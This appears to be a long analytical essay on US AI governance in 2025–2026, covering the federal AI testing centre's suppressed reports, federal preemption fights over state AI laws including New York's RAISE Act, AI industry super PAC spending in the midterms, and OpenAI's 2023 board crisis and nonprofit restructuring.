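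The export controls are weaker evidence that anyone misused the centre, because the centre seems to have had little influence on them. It appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic withdrew it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the controls to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Fall's main role was to hold technical talks with Anthropic while the government looked for a way to restore access.

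The administration also intervened against OpenAI, asking it in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. A request is milder than a formal order, which could mean that officials favoured OpenAI or that they considered Anthropic's models more dangerous. The centre's test results might help to settle this, but the public cannot see them because the administration halted the reports. If it did treat the two companies fairly, it withheld some of the best evidence of that.

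Little evidence so far suggests that a developer captured the centre. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry intended and caused the change, but government officials made this change, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press worry that the White House might soften findings to please technology companies. The White House has the means to do so, but nobody has produced an example.

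### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also gave much of the responsibility for AI policy to a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles among the members, with Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice taking part from outside government. The list is incomplete, but nobody on it works at the centre.

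The task force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and how much responsibility the federal government should have for AI (Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Officials expected it to leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risks. The White House can extend the task force's work or transfer its functions to a government agency, so the centre could still gain from the report.

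Meanwhile, the task force has taken over important contacts with developers. On 3 December its members met six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and agreed dates for the internal controls and outside auditors promised in a voluntary White House accord (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would have if companies hired their own evaluators. The administration has not given a clear answer.

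### The argument for moving closer to the White House

Some people think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's staff. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports this view, because the centre had technical experts and had apparently run tests, but the people making the decision worked elsewhere. A scientist who reports to the national cyber director might at least be heard before the next such decision.

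Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still have its findings made public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Like the American centre, it has no direct regulatory powers. But according to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their new models in 2026 listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

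The British institute also has far more money and more than three times as many staff. Congress gave the American centre $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer counts about $15 million for the American centre, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says the British institute has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

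So far, closer White House involvement has brought the American centre few of these advantages. If The Information's account is right, Kratsios and Cairncross have helped to manage it since about April. During that time the administration left it out of Gold Eagle and stopped its reports, and in November its annual allocation was still $10 million. But only Congress can increase that allocation, and Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre needed more resources. Eight months may also be too short to judge the effect of White House involvement.

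Secrecy can be justified for some of this work, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help criminals. Intelligence agencies also have experience of handling such information. But the centre could withhold the dangerous details and still publish its conclusions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, objects that treating model safety as a national security issue also pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

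### Who objected, and what it cost the White House

The government imposed the export controls and halted the centre's reports in the same month, but the two decisions drew very different reactions. A bipartisan group in Congress demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. Policy experts warned that improvised decisions could damage American leadership in AI. The government withdrew the controls by the end of June, but in August five Democratic senators were still asking how the administration decided to restrict models (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

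This pressure may not have been decisive, since Bessent and Wiles were also urging the Commerce Department to restore access. But the controls immediately took a product away from paying customers, who knew what they had lost and had an official order to challenge. The halt in publication did not hurt anyone in the same way. Developers could still get the centre's feedback in private, while researchers and the public lost access to reports and could only guess what they contained.

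The Associated Press says that members of Congress, whom it does not name, began asking about the missing reports in August, two months after the Wall Street Journal disclosed the halt. Staff at organisations including the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, spoke publicly in favour of nonpartisan expertise. Inside the administration, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. None of these critics had the power to force the White House to respond, which Senator Tillis had done for the Federal Reserve by blocking a nomination.

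OpenAI had more influence than most of the centre's other defenders. In June it published a proposal to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed the centre's importance with officials. It had commercial reasons to do this, because the centre was familiar to OpenAI and could not stop a release, whereas security agencies might judge a model too dangerous and delay it. OpenAI's support therefore shows that it preferred the centre to the likely alternative, but is little evidence of how strictly the centre examined models. There is no report that OpenAI threatened to stop cooperating unless the assessments were published again.

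No one in the White House has faced visible consequences for the intervention. The reported plan would give Cairncross formal authority over some of the centre's senior staff. The people who lost their positions were Burns, the intervention's target, and Fall, whose reasons for leaving are unknown.

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the poll question combined worries about AI with local opposition to data centres, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The election result is therefore poor evidence that voters were punishing the White House for how it treated the testing centre, which few of them knew about.

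New York responded to weak federal oversight by starting its own testing programme in November. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using a $500 million computing partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies make public. It cannot replace a federal centre that has access to models before release.

### Bills to put the centre into law

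Congress has shown more interest in strengthening the centre than in punishing anyone for weakening it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in January 2026 that he wanted to establish the centre permanently because he thought it unhealthy for each new administration to start another agency. In June the House science committee unanimously approved his bill. It would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Obernolte believes the centre needs closer to $100 million, but a House spending rule limited the committee to $20 million.

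The unanimous vote shows the centre has support in both parties. It is weak evidence of a backlash, because Obernolte announced his plan three months before the White House removed Burns. Kratsios also supported the plan, although he wanted the centre to focus on technical standards.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not automatically prevent another halt in publication. To prevent one, Congress would have to require the centre to publish its findings, except for dangerous details, and give some protection to staff who publish them. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

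Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and let it license the private organisations that audit AI developers. Most Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws, so the bill had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

Other legislators want to make testing compulsory but give the work to another agency. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and the NSA would have 30 days to review them, which could be extended by another 30. In most cases a developer could release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. The Commerce Department would write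 the rules, so the centre might help draft them. But the power to hold back a model would go to an intelligence agency that answers to the president and does much of its work in secret.

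## The fight over state AI oversight: federal preemption and a New York primary

While Congress debated the future of the federal testing centre, the states were writing most of the binding rules for AI developers. Federal preemption can make those rules useless, as it did when state officials lost their authority over national banks' mortgages. Protecting officials from removal does not help, because preemption leaves them in their jobs.

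Preemption can also be legitimate. The Constitution lets Congress override state laws on many subjects, and technology companies have a reasonable case for a single national standard. Their trade association, the CCIA, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA president Matt Schruers complains that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He thinks inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would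 adopt AI.

A national law could even strengthen oversight if it gave a federal body more power than the states have now. The effect of a preemption proposal therefore depends heavily on what it would put in place of the state rules.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules for developers in their place. Forty attorneys general and 260 state legislators, from both parties, wrote to Congress to object, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

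That margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, just as the Senate's final vote on Roosevelt's court plan overstated the opposition to that plan. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after an attempt at a compromise failed. Only Senator Thom Tillis, who later defended the Federal Reserve's independence, voted to keep it.

The White House and Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helped finance, supported them. Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman, called the attempt a "Big Tech backroom deal", according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill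 in December.

### Pressure on the states without a new law

Days later, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Even if the order cannot repeal those laws, it can make them expensive for states to keep through lawsuits and lost funding.

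The Justice Department and xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice. EPIC objected that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits only partly explain the change, because Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025.

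In Utah, the White House stopped an AI bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. The bill cleared a committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, and that the bill then died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. AI may have had little to do with his victory, but the dispute with the White House evidently did not ruin his standing with Republican voters. He plans to introduce the bill again.

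The administration also used the Federal Trade Commission. On 1 July 2026, two days after the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the commission's Democratic members, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, which is still only a proposal, a state law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law.

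This kind of pressure does not always work. Industry lobbyists asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

### Where federal law stands

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft of the Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered concessions in return, including twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats still opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the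 freeze in court to get other state measures struck down.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it would bar states from imposing new duties on them for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to change this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

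The list of opponents did not grow with each attempt. Fewer attorneys general signed the letter about the defence bill than the one about the moratorium, and fewer state legislators signed in June 2026 than in June 2025. This comparison is rough, because the proposals differed and the later one was milder. But the coalition was broad from the start, and it has an unusual advantage in fighting preemption because state officials stand to lose their own powers, have staff and lawyers, and can't be dismissed by a president. The scientists who depended on the federal testing centre's reports had no such means of resisting.

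The demands of preemption's supporters changed more. They went from a ten-year block on most state AI laws to a three-year freeze on laws about AI development, and then to preemption limited to three subjects and a few very large developers. Trahan's latest version would let a state go further than Congress on all three subjects.

The November 2026 elections made a broad ban even less likely, whether or not preemption influenced many voters. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships and the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

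### The RAISE Act and its sponsor

New York's RAISE Act is one of the strictest state laws on frontier developers. It requires them to publish a yearly plan for assessing and reducing risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or make false statements. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Both legislative chambers passed it easily in June 2025, when a poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026).

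Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, eight days after Trump's executive order. By then its sponsors had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, to bring the fines closer to California's. That concession probably helped frontier developers more directly than anything in the election that followed.

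The act's lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. In November 2025, before Hochul signed the act, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would oppose him. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave it $25 million. The group wants a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, though it denies opposing regulation.

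Defeating Bores could not repeal the RAISE Act or remove anyone from its new office. One of his campaign strategists thought the effort to defeat him was meant to warn other politicians that regulating AI would end their careers. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, had done something similar in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio.

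Politicians would understand the message, but ordinary voters might not. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan from the beginning to run advertisements about subjects that matter to voters, even if they never mentioned AI. The group's New York advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts. This resembles Martin's tactic of devaluing the target, since voters who dislike Palantir might turn against Bores without considering the AI law. The complaint was also odd coming from Leading the Future, since one of Palantir's founders had given the group money.

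### What the money did in New York

Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives these figures for the largest outside spenders:

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | Elect Bores | More than $13 million |
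| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded partly by AI workers | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |

Later reports put the Public First network's spending at about $15 million, so the groups that supported Bores spent well over twice as much as Leading the Future. But Bloomberg's money also worked against Bores, and when it is included, the two sides spent nearly equal amounts.

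Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 by about 39 percent to 35. But the winner, Lasher, was not a reliable ally for the group. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and he wanted a national moratorium on new data centres and limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" involved in the race that he would not take his cues from either.

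Bores was never the favourite. Lasher had worked for both Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both endorsed him. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning and Lasher 61 percent. The day before the vote, they gave Bores 31 percent and Lasher 68 percent. Polls showed Bores moving from nine points behind in April to within four points in May, and some May polls put him ahead.

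The attack brought him national press coverage that a state assembly member rarely gets, though it may not be why his chances tripled. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The attack also brought him money. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, by the Associated Press journalists Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), reports that groups with ties to Anthropic came to his rescue after the attack advertisements. Employees of AI companies gave his campaign more than $450,000 directly.

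However, Lasher's chances rose over the same months. The rest of the field included well-known candidates such as President Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg and the lawyer George Conway, but its combined chances on Kalshi fell from 29 percent to about 1 percent. The attack may have helped Bores become the main alternative to Lasher, but there is little sign that it hurt Lasher. The market figures also combine the effects of the attack, the $19 million spent in response and everything else in the campaign.

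Bores, an underdog, lost narrowly, but that result alone does not show whether the attack succeeded or backfired. To call it a success, we would need evidence that other legislators dropped or weakened AI bills because of what happened to him. It would count as a backfire if the evidence showed that it made legislators more willing to regulate, or that Leading the Future lost supporters because of it and could not replace them.

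So far, there is more evidence against deterrence than for it. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress in November. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, whose three chairs include a Texas Republican. But legislators who were frightened away from the subject would have little reason to announce it, so this evidence probably understates deterrence.

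### What the attack cost Leading the Future

The clearest loss came from inside OpenAI. In May, during the primary campaign, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's connection with Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group speaks for it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company ever funded the group.

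The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but at the end of September the New York Times reported that they would not give the second half (as related in Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the change to the staff. Two weeks later Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

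This comes closer to a backfire than anything in the election. The employees had influence over a man whose money the group needed. But their complaints began before the primary and also covered some of OpenAI's own lobbying, so the attack on Bores was only one cause. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left after the midterms and intends to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (2026).

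Activists also tried to make Leading the Future's support a liability. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, says in *Bleeding the Future* that more than 50 organisations have joined its call for politicians to refuse the group's help. Hoyle's response to the group's endorsement shows how uncomfortable that help could be for a candidate. She first emphasised that she had not sought its support. After Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, she issued a friendlier statement, which then went through several more revisions.

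### One developer on the side of regulation

Bores also depended on the AI industry. Public First started months after Leading the Future to counter it, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit at the centre of Public First's network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Anthropic therefore did not pay directly for advertisements for Bores, though a restricted gift can cover other costs and free unrestricted money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

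Leading the Future argues that "Anthropic and its allies" started the spending war, although it had named Bores as a target months before Anthropic's February gift. Its argument that Anthropic is not a neutral defender of oversight is stronger. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would benefit from friends among the legislators who write the rules. The RAISE Act applies to Anthropic too and exempts small developers, so it is a poor example of a rule that protects large companies from start-ups. But a legislator who owes his seat to a developer's allies might hesitate to investigate that developer, whichever side it took on regulation.

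Both networks also hid some of their spending from voters. Public First sent $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which then advertised in Colorado for Rutinel and against his opponent. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* found that neither organisation disclosed the transfer before the primary. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, which Bot Mutiny summarises. The Public First transfer was legal, but a watchdog group alleges that Leading the Future's arrangement broke disclosure rules.

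### The midterm elections and public opinion

Leading the Future appeared to do well in November. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the whole cycle, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

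Such success rates depend heavily on which races a group chooses. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the likely winner but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

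Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Republicans backed by the group also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. Public First backed losing candidates too, mostly Republicans. Since Republicans lost almost everywhere, these defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought of the AI money.

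Polls show much wider support for regulation than the Bores result might suggest. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of American adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But in New York's 12th district, voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either leading candidate.

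Even when industry-backed candidates won, they did not always support the industry's positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

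The industry may not need to win many elections to prevent strict federal rules. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, and the president could veto whatever they pass. But a law that overrides state rules would normally need 60 votes too. Republicans tried to avoid that threshold in 2025 by putting the moratorium in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but they will lose their majority in January.

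## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the company's restructuring

State AI laws check OpenAI from outside, and its president has helped pay for a campaign to override them. The company also had an unusually powerful internal check, a nonprofit board that owed no duty to investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders expected to need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2024). The directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

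Investors had no seats on the board, and the company warned them they might never see a return. The board chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive, so it had better formal protection than most regulators. But it relied for information on a company that needed investors' money.

### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

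On Saturday investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal followed a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety. The directors gave staff no examples of what Altman had concealed.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team.

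By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair alongside Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer role, and Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

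A law firm reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

### What the directors lacked

OpenAI's staff took only about three days to organise against the oversight body. Many had a financial motive, because they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Many also admired him, and some may have signed the staff letter because their colleagues had. The letter does not show which motive mattered most.

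Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that OpenAI used, so Altman could have rebuilt much of the laboratory there. The directors would have kept their legal authority over a company with almost no staff. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That might have been legally correct, since the directors' duty was to humanity, but it gave employees no reason to stay.

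The directors also let their opponents explain the dispute. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the board had told staff this on the first day, some might have hesitated to sign the letter calling for the board to resign. El Salvador's legislature had removed judges just as quickly, but it had far more political support than OpenAI's directors did.

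Caputo cites Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita's argument that no internal safety structure will survive unless a power built into the company's foundations can counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI's board had such a power and still lost to the chief executive. Caputo writes that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left by October 2024.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

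In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's supervisory role. The for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

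OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined in 2019 and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The constraint was real, since SoftBank, which agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, could invest less if OpenAI failed to complete a restructuring that year. But OpenAI also complained in its announcement that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, a limit the nonprofit's founders had intended.

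Several groups opposed the plan:

- Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI, had sued in 2024 to stop it from abandoning its nonprofit commitments. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected.
- Former employees objected publicly. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, warned that a well-funded nonprofit on the side could give the business licence to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).
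- A coalition of California charities asked the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets.

None of these opponents could stop the plan without a court's help, but two state officials had much stronger legal positions. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case meant "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 in response to news of the planned conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired a financial adviser and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

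On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). But it kept the parts of the plan that investors cared about most, ordinary shares and the end of the profit caps. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

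### Subpoenas to critical nonprofits

While the attorneys general reviewed the new plan, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena documents from its critics, including at least seven nonprofits. One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him a subpoena at home during dinner. The subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported. The Midas Project, another small critic, said that OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, officials and former employees the group had talked to about the restructuring.

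Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was trying to find out whether Musk was funding its opponents. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting part of Musk's position, so some questions were reasonable. The demand for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, because a state safety law had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk.

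In the best-known reaction from inside the company, Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. The story also brought Encode far more attention than it usually received. But a small charity has to spend money and time dealing with subpoenas even if it never hands over a document, and the bad publicity did OpenAI little harm. The attorneys general accepted its restructuring less than three weeks after Calvin's post.

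### What the attorneys general obtained

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

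Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics including Calvin and a former OpenAI employee, compares the outcome with the old structure and the original plan. The table draws mainly on that comparison.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety grounds |
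| Directors' duty | The mission comes first | Balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Only the mission on safety and security, a balance on other matters |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent and the warrant, with no claim to profits above a cap |
| Attorneys general's reach | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The Foundation's decisions and the terms of the settlement |

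The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months and cannot choose the replacements. If each share carried one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined shares to reach two-thirds without the Foundation at the time of the settlement.

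The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI had not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers in more detail, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far those powers extend.

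California's terms, published by California Department of Justice (2025), also require:

- 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights
- notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority
- regular meetings with the attorney general's office, and annual public reports on progress towards the mission
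- a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year

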